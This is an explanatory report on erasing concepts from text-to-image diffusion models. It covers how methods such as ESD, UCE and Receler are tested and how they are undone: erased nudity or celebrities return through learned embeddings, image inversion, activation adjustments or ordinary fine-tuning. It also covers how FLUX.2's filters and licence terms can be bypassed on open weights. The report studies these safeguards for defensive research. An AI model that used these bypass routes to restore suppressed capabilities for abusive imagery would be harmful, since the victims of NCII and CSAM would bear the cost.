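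Erasing several concepts from the same model can cause the edits to interfere with one another. CeFlune, a method developed by Li, Liu and colleagues, succeeded 96% of the time on average when it erased each of five concepts from a separate copy of a model. When it erased all five from one copy, the average fell to 84%, and the rate for nudity fell to 65%.

### Training against evasive prompts

ESD and UCE define a concept by its name, but a user may describe the same thing in other words. Adversarially trained methods try to account for this by searching during training for inputs that still produce the concept, then training the model further to suppress it for those inputs too.

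*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces a method called AdvUnlearn. Early attempts seriously damaged ordinary pictures, so the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's output on a set of harmless prompts. They also found that editing the text encoder gave better protection than editing the denoiser. The edited encoder worked in several diffusion models, but users of an open model could replace it with the original.

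Another method, STEREO, alternates between searching for such inputs and erasing again. Receler adds small modules after the cross-attention layers and trains them against adversarial prompts. Weng and colleagues compared Receler with ESD and UCE on ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes. Given plain prompts, the original model drew the requested thing 96% of the time. The rate was 27% after ESD, 19% after UCE and 15% after Receler.

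Receler's lead is small here because the prompts were ordinary, and adversarial training mainly helps against people who try to get around the erasure. It is also slow. In a timing test by Li, Liu and colleagues, AdvUnlearn took 53 hours to erase parachutes.

### Erasure in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers in place of the earlier denoiser, which complicates erasure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) explains that these models have no separate cross-attention layers to edit and that they encode prompts with T5 as well as CLIP. They also predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy latent should move, instead of the noise.

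ESD can be adapted to models that predict velocity instead of noise. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) left ESD out of its Flux experiments because ESD works on noise predictions. But *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that applies the same negative guidance to velocities, and *GEM* (2026) ran ESD on Flux by training the layers that process text and image together. It is less clear which weights to train, and *GEM* left out Receler and STEREO because neither worked on the newer models.

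Researchers have also designed methods for these models. *EraseAnything++* (2026) edits the 12-billion-parameter Flux.1 [dev] and a video generator. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimisation, which means training the model to produce pictures that score higher. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) steers Flux during sampling without any training, so it shares SLD's weakness in an open model.

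Li, Liu and colleagues tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The erasure rate in the table is the share of pictures in which a detector did not find the erased concept, averaged over nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object. The CLIP score is 100 times the cosine similarity between ordinary captions and the pictures the edited model makes for them, so a drop means the model has become worse at unrelated requests.

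| Method | Erasure rate, SD 1.4 | CLIP score, SD 1.4 | Erasure rate, SD 3 | CLIP score, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25.8 | 31% | 25.4 |
| UCE | 69% | 25.7 | 35% | 25.4 |
| ESD | 86% | 25.0 | 96% | 21.4 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 92% | 24.4 | 93% | 24.8 |
| SalUn | 87% | 25.5 | 93% | 25.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 88% | 25.6 | 98% | 15.2 |
| CeFlune | 97% | 24.6 | 97% | 24.8 |

SalUn trains only the weights that matter most for the concept, and ConceptPrune deletes such weights. CeFlune compares the activity of the model's linear layers under a prompt that names the concept and under an empty prompt, then trains the layers whose activity differs. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changed six layers, about 1% of the model.

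A method's results on the old model did not reliably predict its results on Stable Diffusion 3. UCE had removed most of the concepts from the old model but had almost no effect on the new one. ESD still erased them but did much more damage to other pictures, and ConceptPrune ruined the model. Li, Liu and colleagues adapted these older methods to Stable Diffusion 3 themselves, so better adaptations might score higher. UCE did suppress most of the objects in *Double Projections*' tests on Flux, though it was less effective on churches and petrol pumps.

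### Defining the target with pictures

Some methods published in 2026 use images as well as text to specify what the model should lose. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, present one called TICoE. It has a language model write many descriptions of the target, such as different kinds of church, and embeds each one. At every training step it mixes them into a single embedding:

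$$e_c=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The random weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1, so the mixture lies between the original descriptions. TICoE also gives the denoiser reference pictures of the target concept at several scales, to help it separate the concept from things that look similar. It then trains the model towards an ESD-style target.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, use pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair contains the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it. For nudity, they made 109 pairs by adding clothes and keeping the person, pose and scene. They then calculated the noise prediction that would lead the denoiser from the first picture to the second:

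$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Here z_t is the noisy latent of the original picture, z_ref is the clean latent of the edited one, and α_t and σ_t are the proportions of picture and noise at step t. If the denoiser predicts this target, removing the predicted noise leaves the edited picture. Xiang and colleagues train the model to predict this target with both the original prompt and an empty one, because a model trained only with the original prompt may still be able to draw the concept without it. They also train the model to keep its predictions for the edited pictures close to those of the original model.

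VisualErase removed Van Gogh's style from every picture in a test with plain prompts, and the quality of ordinary pictures barely changed. It gives the developer more control than ESD, since the edited pictures show exactly what should replace the concept. But it needs pictures of the concept, and a developer can't simply gather those when the concept is child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

### How researchers measure success

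A test of erasure has to measure whether the concept is gone and whether the model still works for everything else. Researchers usually check for the concept by running a classifier or detector on the generated images. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) instead uses CLIP to score how well each image matches the erased concept (lower is better), and uses FID for concepts that should remain.

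A high erasure rate alone can be misleading. A method called SAeUron reached 100% in Li, Liu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the model's CLIP score fell from 25.8 to 14.1. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, the model never drew an apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog when prompted for one.

Nudity scores from different papers also can't be compared unless the detector, threshold and prompts all match. Most studies use a detector called NudeNet, but they count different things. Li, Liu and colleagues counted any exposed body part on a list that included feet, bellies and armpits, with a detection score above 0.45. *Differential Vector Erasure* used a threshold of 0.6. A picture of someone in sandals could therefore count as a failure in one study and not in another. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged pictures that weren't explicit, and switched to a model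 that can judge the whole scene.

The usual test of whether a model can still draw everything else uses a large set of captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Li, Xiong and colleagues point out that most of these captions have little to do with the erased concept. A model trained to forget guns can do well on kitchens and buses even if it can no longer draw a camera.

### Damage to related concepts

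Li, Xiong and colleagues looked for this kind of damage by scoring how well edited models preserved permitted things that resemble the erased concept or appear in similar settings. They erased guns from one set of models and tench, a freshwater fish, from another.

| Method | Phone, after erasing guns | Camera, after erasing guns | Goldfish, after erasing tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% | 98% |
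| ESD | 80% | 68% | 76% |
| UCE | 94% | 87% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 86% | 70% |
| Co-Erasing | 53% | 40% | 48% |
| TICoE | 96% | 92% | 96% |

*EMMA* (2025) explains that Forget-Me-Not trains the model to ignore the erased words. Co-Erasing, an earlier attempt to use pictures, did the most damage, probably because the model learned to avoid shapes and backgrounds that guns share with other things. TICoE's high scores suggest that pictures can help if the method separates the target from its surroundings, though TICoE's developers also designed the test.

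Art styles show the same pattern. Li, Liu and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then asked for pictures in the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. The original model missed the requested style in 6% of pictures. It missed 37% after ESD, 27% after AdvUnlearn, 23% after CeFlune and 13% after UCE, but UCE had removed Van Gogh's style from only 44% of pictures. ESD and AdvUnlearn did not make the model miss everyday objects more often, and the CLIP scores of those pictures fell only slightly, so a test limited to such objects would have shown little damage.

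Erasure can also miss things it should cover. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a model could still draw a red car after researchers erased "car", and that erasing "red car" made its pictures of red buses worse. Erasing each specific kind of a thing in turn worked better than erasing all the kinds at once or only the general term, but it takes more work, and a developer may not think of every kind.

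These tests use objects and painters, so they don't cover the permitted subjects closest to nudity, such as swimwear, breastfeeding, medical illustration and classical sculpture. Li, Liu and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence of how erasing nudity affects such subjects. Three methods (SalUn, AdvUnlearn and AGE) harmed ordinary pictures more when they erased nudity than when they erased any of the other five concepts. SalUn's CLIP score was 23.1 after erasing nudity and at least 25.8 after erasing each of the others. This is probably because everyday captions often mention people, and the methods disturbed the model's general representation of bodies, much as Stability AI's filter did in Stable Diffusion 2. Several other methods, including UCE, showed no such drop.

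## Does an erased concept stay erased?

Researchers usually test erasure by prompting the model with the concept's name and checking whether the concept appears in the picture. A model that draws an empty field for "church" passes. But diffusion models also draw something coherent when the prompt is a string of random letters, so the empty field doesn't show whether the edit removed the model's ability to draw churches or only the link between the word and the picture.

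Typed prompts alone may not reveal whether a model has lost the ability to generate a concept or only stopped linking the concept's name to it. People who have the weights can also give the model other kinds of input, change how it samples, and train it further, so they may still be able to generate the concept if only the link to its name is gone.

### Avoidance and removal

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) describe two ways an edit could work. Guidance-based avoidance interferes with how the prompt steers the denoiser, so the picture moves away from the concept. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt.

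Bayes' rule shows where the two differ. For a picture x and a prompt c,

$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

Avoidance changes P(c | x), which is how well picture x fits prompt c, while removal lowers P(x), the probability that the model produces x without a prompt.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Without a prompt, the original model draws a church once in 100 pictures, or odds of 1 to 99. The prompt "church" multiplies those odds by 10,000. The last column shows the effect of an equally strong cue that doesn't use the word, such as part of a picture of a church.

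| Model | Odds of a church without a prompt | Effect of the word "church" | Churches when prompted by name | Churches with the other cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 to 99 | × 10,000 | 99% | 99% |
| After avoidance | 1 to 99 | × 0.1 | 0.1% | 99% |
| After removal | 1 to 10,000,000 | × 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A test that types the name gives the same score to both edited models. Only the other cue tells them apart.

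### Tests that go around the name

Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three painters' styles. The methods were UCE, both versions of ESD, STEREO, gradient ascent, task vector, and RECE. Gradient ascent trains the denoiser to get worse at pictures of the concept. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at the concept, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE makes a fast edit like UCE's, then repeats it on embeddings that still produce the concept.

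The table, from the study's preprint, shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. In one test, the model received an embedding learned from example pictures instead of the concept's name. In another, the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. A third test added extra noise at every step and kept the best of several attempts, so its rates are higher than a single attempt would give. The last column shows how often the model drew unrelated things correctly.

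| Method | Plain name | Learned embedding | Unfinished picture | Extra noise | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 43% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 38% | 31% | 71% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 37% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

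All seven methods appear to work when the tester types the erased concept's name. UCE and ESD fail every other test to some degree, as expected if they work by avoidance. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work mainly this way. The noise test is especially informative because it uses the original prompt, with no picture or specially optimised input.

Gradient ascent and STEREO come closer to removing the concept, but they damage the model more. Drawing everything worse can't be the only reason they resist the tests. Gradient ascent's score on unrelated things is about a third lower than UCE's, while its score on the unfinished pictures is lower by a factor of almost 40.

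Even the stronger methods failed some tests. When the original model drew 10 steps instead of 5, STEREO's rate rose from 3% to 21%. The task vector model resisted learned embeddings but could still fill in the missing middle of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the two mechanisms as tendencies and advise developers to use several different tests.

In the same study, models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one substitute for each concept as the erasure grew stronger, while those erased with ESD produced a variety of pictures. The consistent substitutes fit the theory, since a model that still steers towards churches but assigns them a low probability should produce the nearest probable image instead. They are weaker evidence than the recovery rates, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

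### Words, embeddings and images

*M-ErasureBench* compares three kinds of input more systematically. Weng and colleagues used it to test ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 150 prompts per category and a detector to check the pictures. Besides plain prompts, whose results are in the previous section, they tried learned embeddings, inverted images, and prompts optimised by an attack program.

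Inversion runs the denoising process backwards, from a finished picture to the noise from which the model would produce it. Image-editing tools use it to alter existing photographs. The testers prepared the embeddings and the inverted images once with the original model and once with the erased one. The results below for inverted images are for an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
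| Plain prompt | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Optimised prompt | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Image inverted with the original model | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Image inverted with the erased model | 93% | 95% | 94% |

Receler's adversarial training worked against the kind of input it had trained on. It held up against optimised prompts and partly against embeddings, but not against inverted images. Anyone can use the erased model's own weights if they are open, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for open models. Weng and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that an outsider has this access, which is right for a closed model.

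A high rate for inverted images may partly reflect copying. The starting noise came from a picture that already contained the aeroplane or the dog, and running the process backwards and then forwards should roughly return that picture. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) therefore also measures how probable the starting noise is, and finds that a model could still plausibly produce pictures of a concept that has been erased from it.

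Weng and colleagues' results also support this. With an empty prompt, the concept reappeared in more than 92% of pictures for every method. When the prompt named the concept, the lowest rate among the methods was just over 50%. Naming the concept made it less likely to appear, which makes sense if the edit trained the model to steer away from the name.

The paper's remedy, IRECE, finds the part of the image that matches the erased concept during generation and replaces it with noise. It cut the rate for images inverted with the erased model to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE. Because IRECE runs in the sampling loop, it can help a company that hosts the model, but it doesn't restrict people who run their own copy.

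Attack papers have repeatedly found that some unusual input still brings an erased concept back from most edited models.

### Looking inside the erased model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the activity inside edited models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to fur or to brushwork.

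They trained the autoencoders only on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied them to both the original and the erased model. To isolate a concept, they compared pairs of prompts that described the same scene but differed in one detail, such as having a cat instead of a dog. They looked for features that responded strongly to the cat in the original model and weakly after erasure. They combined about 30 such features into a fixed adjustment, using values from the original model, and added it to the erased model's activations while it generated new scenes, without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they made an adjustment from randomly chosen features.

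The audit covered 6 erasure methods and 13 concepts, or 78 combinations, of which 67 gave enough usable pictures. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the adjustment brought it back at least 20 percentage points more often than the random one did. By this rule, the concept was recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations.

Erased objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in only 14 of 39. Nudity reappeared in 48% to 77% of the test pictures, depending on the erasure method. It appeared in at most 6% with the random adjustment and in 91% with the original model.

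These figures somewhat overstate the audit's success. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, and the total of 40 counts a success with either. They had also seen some test results before settling the design, and they call this part exploratory. In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance, the adjustment succeeded in 7 of 48 pictures and the random one in none, short of the 20-point margin they had set. A trial on a Flux model showed almost no difference, with 11 successes against 8. The detector also accepted some pictures that showed cat fur but no cat.

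Shi and colleagues leave open whether the erased model kept the ability to draw a cat or assembled one from information in the adjustment. An adjustment built for the wrong concept worked only 4% of the time on average, compared with 40% for the right one, so the models weren't just reacting to any disturbance. But the adjustment carries information from the original model, and it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Repeating the test on a model that had never seen a cat would help separate the two explanations.

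Failing to bring a concept back doesn't prove that it was removed, either. The selected features mostly failed to restore Van Gogh's and Monet's brushwork, but a cruder adjustment succeeded. It added the average difference between the original model's activity with and without the concept.

The audit also requires the original model. Anyone can download the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, but someone who has it does not need to repair an erased copy. If a developer erased a concept before the first release and never published the earlier weights, outsiders could not use this method.

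### Return after harmless training

Some of the best evidence that models retain erased concepts comes from training them further on images that don't show those concepts. A model can't learn a particular actor's face from pictures of other people, so if the face comes back after such training, the information was probably still in the weights.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested this with seven erasure methods. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with objects and with a group of unsafe subjects (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). The table shows how often models treated with six of the methods generated the erased content before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff retrains the model much as ESD does, and SHS, like SalUn, first picks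 out the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → over 99% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → over 99% | 40% → 85% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The training in this experiment undid the erasure unintentionally, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes an edited model for an innocent purpose could remove the restriction without knowing it. In one test with MACE, erased celebrities began to reappear after 20 training steps. Some models drew an erased thing when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when it asked for an aeroplane.

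UCE's results look excellent for celebrities and objects, but it had barely suppressed the unsafe subjects in the first place, so there was little left to return. In Lu and colleagues' tests, learned embeddings also brought concepts back from UCE more often than from any other method. The celebrity results are probably strong because UCE redirects the name itself, and training on other celebrities never uses that name, so it doesn't repair the link. The model can still generate the erased concept if a user finds another way to prompt for it.

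Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the return, based on a simplified linear model. Fine-tuning moves the weights in some direction, and erasure had emptied certain directions that the concept depended on. If u is one of those directions, with length 1, and Δ is the change made by fine-tuning, then the amount of change along u is

$$|\Delta\cdot u|$$

With u = (1, 0) and Δ = (0.3, 0.9), the emptied direction changes by 0.3, although nobody intended to change it. Only training exactly perpendicular to u leaves it unchanged, which is unlikely when the new pictures have anything in common with the old concept. The researchers also prove that a small overlap can cause a large change in directions where the new pictures vary little. Their proof limits the size of the change but not which way it goes, so it explains why an edit doesn't stay in place better than why the old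 concept returns. Another limitation is that real denoisers aren't linear.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues found the same weakness with a different design in *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025). They took models with one concept erased and fine-tuned them on ten others, one after another, using 50 generated pictures of each. For a model with golf balls erased, the ten ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They told the image generator to leave golf balls out of the training pictures and used a classifier to discard any picture that still contained one.

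According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the rate for golf balls rose from 0% to 54% for ESD. The rate rose to 15% for MACE, 11% for UCE and 4% for Receler. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) says the study shows that fine-tuning consistently revives erased content across all the methods, but this claim is too strong for objects.

That claim is closer to the truth for nudity. The rate of nudity rose from 24% to 73% for ESD, from 16% to 70% for MACE, and from 0% to 61% for Receler, compared with 95% for the original model. MACE and Receler still don't meet George and colleagues' formal definition of revival, because it also requires the CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match their prompts, to return almost to the original model's level. But for a developer who wants to prevent nudity, a model that draws it has failed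 even if it follows the prompt badly. The test used only 20 prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but increases this large are hard to attribute to chance.

Other studies also found that erased abilities often remain in the model. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested six erasure methods and found that small changes to the weights could often restore the concept. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100% after further training on only the other examples.

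Erasure differs from training data filtering in that an erased concept can return without any pictures of it. Creţu and colleagues needed pictures of children to restore what their filter had removed.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the user is responsible when the user unknowingly restores an erased concept by fine-tuning the model. Developers could at least test whether their edits survive ordinary fine-tuning and publish the results, so that people who build on the models know what to expect.

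### Erasure that resists relearning

*Projected Gradient Unlearning* lists three requirements for good erasure: the model doesn't produce the concept, it doesn't produce it under synonyms, and it can still produce unrelated concepts. All three describe the model at release. In an open model, the erasure must also last through further training, and the paper proposes a defence against concepts that return through fine-tuning.

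Xiang and colleagues' VisualErase, which trains on pairs of pictures with and without the concept, closes one of the gaps that the audits exposed. The team tested it with seven attacks, six based on prompts or embeddings and one that used inverted images and no text. The image-based attack recovered Van Gogh's style 76% of the time from the original model, 68% from AdvUnlearn, 60% from ESD and 46% from STEREO, but it never succeeded against VisualErase. The highest success rate of any of the seven attacks against VisualErase was 8% for a celebrity's likeness and 0.1% for nudity.

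This is a considerable improvement, and it shows that a model can fail to reproduce an inverted picture. But all seven attacks leave the weights unchanged, so they don't measure how well the erasure would survive fine-tuning.

Immunisation methods prepare a model's weights so that later training on an unwanted concept makes little progress, but training on other things still works. An earlier method, IMMA, needs a separate preparation for each kind of fine-tuning it should resist, while *GIFT* (2025), by Abdalla and colleagues, uses one preparation for all of them.

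Abdalla and colleagues found that a LoRA trained on a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model edited with ESD easily relearned the erased concept, while one trained on a model immunised with GIFT did not. Across 26 immunised models, GIFT suppressed unwanted concepts about as well as IMMA by one measure and did less damage to permitted ones. Kamachee and colleagues report that a model immunised with GIFT withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW content and could still learn from harmless images.

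### What 2,500 steps means

Let r(k) be the share of pictures that contain the erased concept after k steps of fine-tuning. Ordinary tests of erasure report r(0). A claim of resistance up to K steps means

$$r(k)\le r_{\max}\quad\text{for every }k\le K$$

where r_max is the highest rate that the researchers will tolerate. With K = 2,500, this says much more than a test of r(0), and a model that meets it should survive a lot of casual fine-tuning.

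The amount of training in a step depends on how many pictures it uses, though. Counting repeats, 2,500 steps process 10,000 pictures at 4 per step and 160,000 at 64 per step. The learning rate, the choice of pictures and the weights being trained also affect how fast a model relearns. "Up to" means that 2,500 was the best result in the conditions tested, not a guarantee for every setting.

Time is a low barrier, since 2,500 steps take about 42 minutes if each step takes one second. Independent teams may also find faster ways to undo a defence than its inventors did. Casper and colleagues reported figures of only several hundred steps, mostly for language models.

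A determined person could train for longer, use more pictures or try different settings, or could simply use an older model without the restriction.

The number of steps also measures only the effort required of the first person who succeeds, who can then share the retrained model for everyone else to download. Kamachee and colleagues still think such barriers are worth building, partly because a substantial fraction of the people who make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) are teenagers. Many of them would probably give up if they had to retrain a model themselves, but the barrier protects their victims only while an already retrained model is hard to find.

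## How do recent open image models combine trained-in restrictions with filters?

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, has the best-documented safeguards of any developer of recent open image models. It filters its training data, trains the finished model to suppress certain subjects, supplies filters, sets licence terms and sends takedown requests. Its founders include former Stability AI staff who helped create Stable Diffusion.

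Suppose that a model draws a forbidden picture for a share r of abusive requests, and that a filter misses a share m of those pictures. The share of requests that succeed is then

$$r\times m$$

If the model produces a prohibited image for 4% of the requests for one (r) and the filter misses 5% of those images (m), only 0.2% of requests succeed. Two mediocre safeguards can therefore work well together. In practice m may be higher, because a request disguised well enough to get past the training may also lead to a picture that is hard to classify. With open weights, whoever runs the model can skip the filter, which makes m 100%, and can raise r by fine-tuning.

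### FLUX.2, from training data to takedowns

The largest open version of FLUX.2, [dev], has 32 billion parameters, and four smaller versions, named [klein], have 4 or 9 billion. All of them can edit pictures as well as make new ones, which creates a risk that the first Stable Diffusion's text prompts did not. According to the model's documentation, reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2-dev*, the model can keep a character consistent with a reference picture without any fine-tuning. Someone can therefore make a fake picture of a real person from one uploaded photograph, instead of training a LoRA on 20 photographs of her. Safeguards for such a model have to cover edits to photographs as well as written requests.

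The first safeguard is filtering the training data. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that Black Forest Labs removed several categories of nude and pornographic images, as well as known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company wanted to prevent the model from reproducing harmful content or combining lawful features into an unlawful picture. It had help finding known abuse images from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity it had joined in March 2025, according to the IWF's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025).

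Stability AI published the detector and threshold it used for Stable Diffusion 2, but Black Forest Labs hasn't disclosed its detector, its threshold or how many images it removed. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), a general statement about the FLUX models required by California law, lists broad sources such as private purchases, paid contractors, usage data and synthetic data. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no public dataset for FLUX.2 [dev]. Outsiders therefore can't audit the filter as David Thiel audited LAION-5B, and have to rely on the company's claim that it worked.

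After the main training, the company fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts and behaviours. These rounds covered written prompts and attempts to turn an uploaded photograph into non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or CSAM. The company doesn't name its method, so the published tests of concept erasure can't show how deeply these concepts and behaviours are suppressed.

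According to the documentation that Unsloth reproduces, the filters check inputs and outputs for sexual content and copyright problems. This is broader than Stable Diffusion's original checker, which checked only finished pictures. The filters are still outside the weights. The file list on the official download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, includes a text encoder, a transformer and an autoencoder but no filter, so the filters apparently belong to the code for running the model. That code also contains an example of an invisible watermark, much as Stable Diffusion's did.

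After release, the company looks for patterns of abuse and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. It can ban people from its own hosted service, but it can only ask others to remove copies of the models.

### The February 2026 evaluation

Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to attack the models before release. The attacks included direct requests, disguised requests, and requests that assembled a forbidden picture from harmless parts. Attacks on image editing included attempts to undress a person in a photograph or make the person look younger. Cinder ran the same tests on open models from other companies. The comparison used about 3,800 prompts.

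Human labellers judged whether each picture was potential NCII by considering whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. This is much closer to the actual harm than counting exposed body parts, as most studies of concept erasure do. The labellers also recorded how a model avoided a request, for example by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture.

The five FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as the other popular open models. The fine-tuning cut violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development). The small [klein] models, which the company expected people to run at home most often, did best.

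These results suggest that filtering the training data was not enough. If filtering had removed the ability to make such pictures, the fine-tuning would have had little left to suppress. A 98% cut divides the violation rate by 50, which could account for the whole tenfold advantage over other models. A 77% cut divides it by only about 4.3, so if that model also had a tenfold advantage, something else must have contributed, plausibly the filtered data. The company doesn't report results for a version trained on unfiltered data, which would separate the effects of filtering and fine-tuning.

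The main weakness of the comparison is that Black Forest Labs could prepare FLUX.2 for it. Cinder tested the models throughout their development, and Black Forest Labs used the findings to plan further fine-tuning. Nobody reports that the rival developers had the same help. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, FLUX.2 would do better on this test than on attacks its developers had never seen. Black Forest Labs also commissioned the work, decided to include rival models, and published the results itself. A tenfold gap is too large to dismiss, but an independent team with new prompts might find a smaller one.

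The comparison also gives violation rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If Hunyuan failed on 80% of prompts, a model with a tenth of its violation rate failed on 8%, and someone making independent attempts would need 36 of them for a 95% chance of success. If Hunyuan failed on 20%, the other model failed on 2%, and the same chance would take 149 attempts. At ten seconds a picture, the attempts would take about 6 minutes in the first case and 25 in the second. Both would discourage a curious person more than a determined one, but the relative figures don't show which is closer to the truth. The figures also combine different tests, because models that couldn't edit pictures were tested only on the written prompts.

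The company acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing that an attacker needs. This is reasonable for the filtered data, since the attacker has to supply the missing pictures. It is more doubtful for the suppressed concepts, because in Suriyakumar and colleagues' experiments even harmless fine-tuning brought back much of what several erasure methods had suppressed. The company could have learned something about this resistance, without anyone making abuse images, by fine-tuning its final models on lawful pictures of adult nudity and counting the steps until nudity returned.

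Cinder's later tests suggested that ordinary moderation in a finished product could catch nearly all the remaining violations. The trained-in restriction helps honest websites that run FLUX.2 by leaving their filters fewer pictures to catch.

### From forbidden uses to required filters

The licence is meant to make deployers use such filters. The first Stable Diffusion's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, didn't require anyone to run a filter. It allowed commercial use but listed forbidden uses, such as harming minors, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the same restrictions.

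Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* also forbids making CSAM and NCII, and it requires users to either run a content filter or have their pictures reviewed for unlawful content before showing or sending them to anyone. The terms cover everyone who downloads or uses the model and extend to any fine-tuned version.

The new clause probably changes little for a person at home, because looking at each picture before sharing it seems to satisfy the review option without a filter. It matters more for websites and apps that make pictures for the public, where nobody can look at every picture and a filter is the practical choice.

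A user who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and has to stop using the model. A user must also cover Black Forest Labs' losses from any claim brought because of their failure to run a filter. The company may contact known deployers at random to check that they have a filter or a review process. Enforcing these terms depends on knowing who the deployer is. The official download page asks people to share their contact information and accept the licence, but Unsloth offers an unmodified copy under the same terms without this step, so Black Forest Labs doesn't learn who downloads it.

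Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable", which is right about private users but less convincing about businesses. A service that sells fake nudes has to advertise and take payments, so it is easier to find than its customers. The licence gives Black Forest Labs its own grounds for complaint against that service and against a site that hosts a harmful fine-tuned version. But a service can hide its owners or operate in a country where Black Forest Labs would struggle to sue, and the licence doesn't oblige the company to act.

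Companies need a paid licence to run FLUX [dev] models commercially, and Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) govern how they host the models. These customers are among the least likely to make abuse images, and they are probably the easiest to hold to a filter requirement, because Black Forest Labs knows who they are and they could lose their contracts.

Black Forest Labs released two of the five FLUX.2 models, [klein] 4B and its base version, without the filter clause. Both use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits almost any use. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the documentation for the base version, encourages filters but doesn't require them. It lists uses that the company considers out of bounds, including NCII, but states that nothing in the document changes the licence. The company's customer help page *Can I use the API for a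 commercial application?* (2026) describes the 4B model's terms as "fully open, no restrictions". Making abuse images with the model is still a crime in many places, but the company can't treat a missing filter as a breach of the licence.

The Apache licence lets a small business build a product without negotiating terms or paying fees, and the 4B models fit on an ordinary gaming graphics card. The [klein] models also did best in Cinder's tests, which makes the choice of licence easier to defend. But those tests, the developer's best evidence of safety, covered only the models as released. They didn't cover fine-tuned versions, although the developer recommends the base version for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

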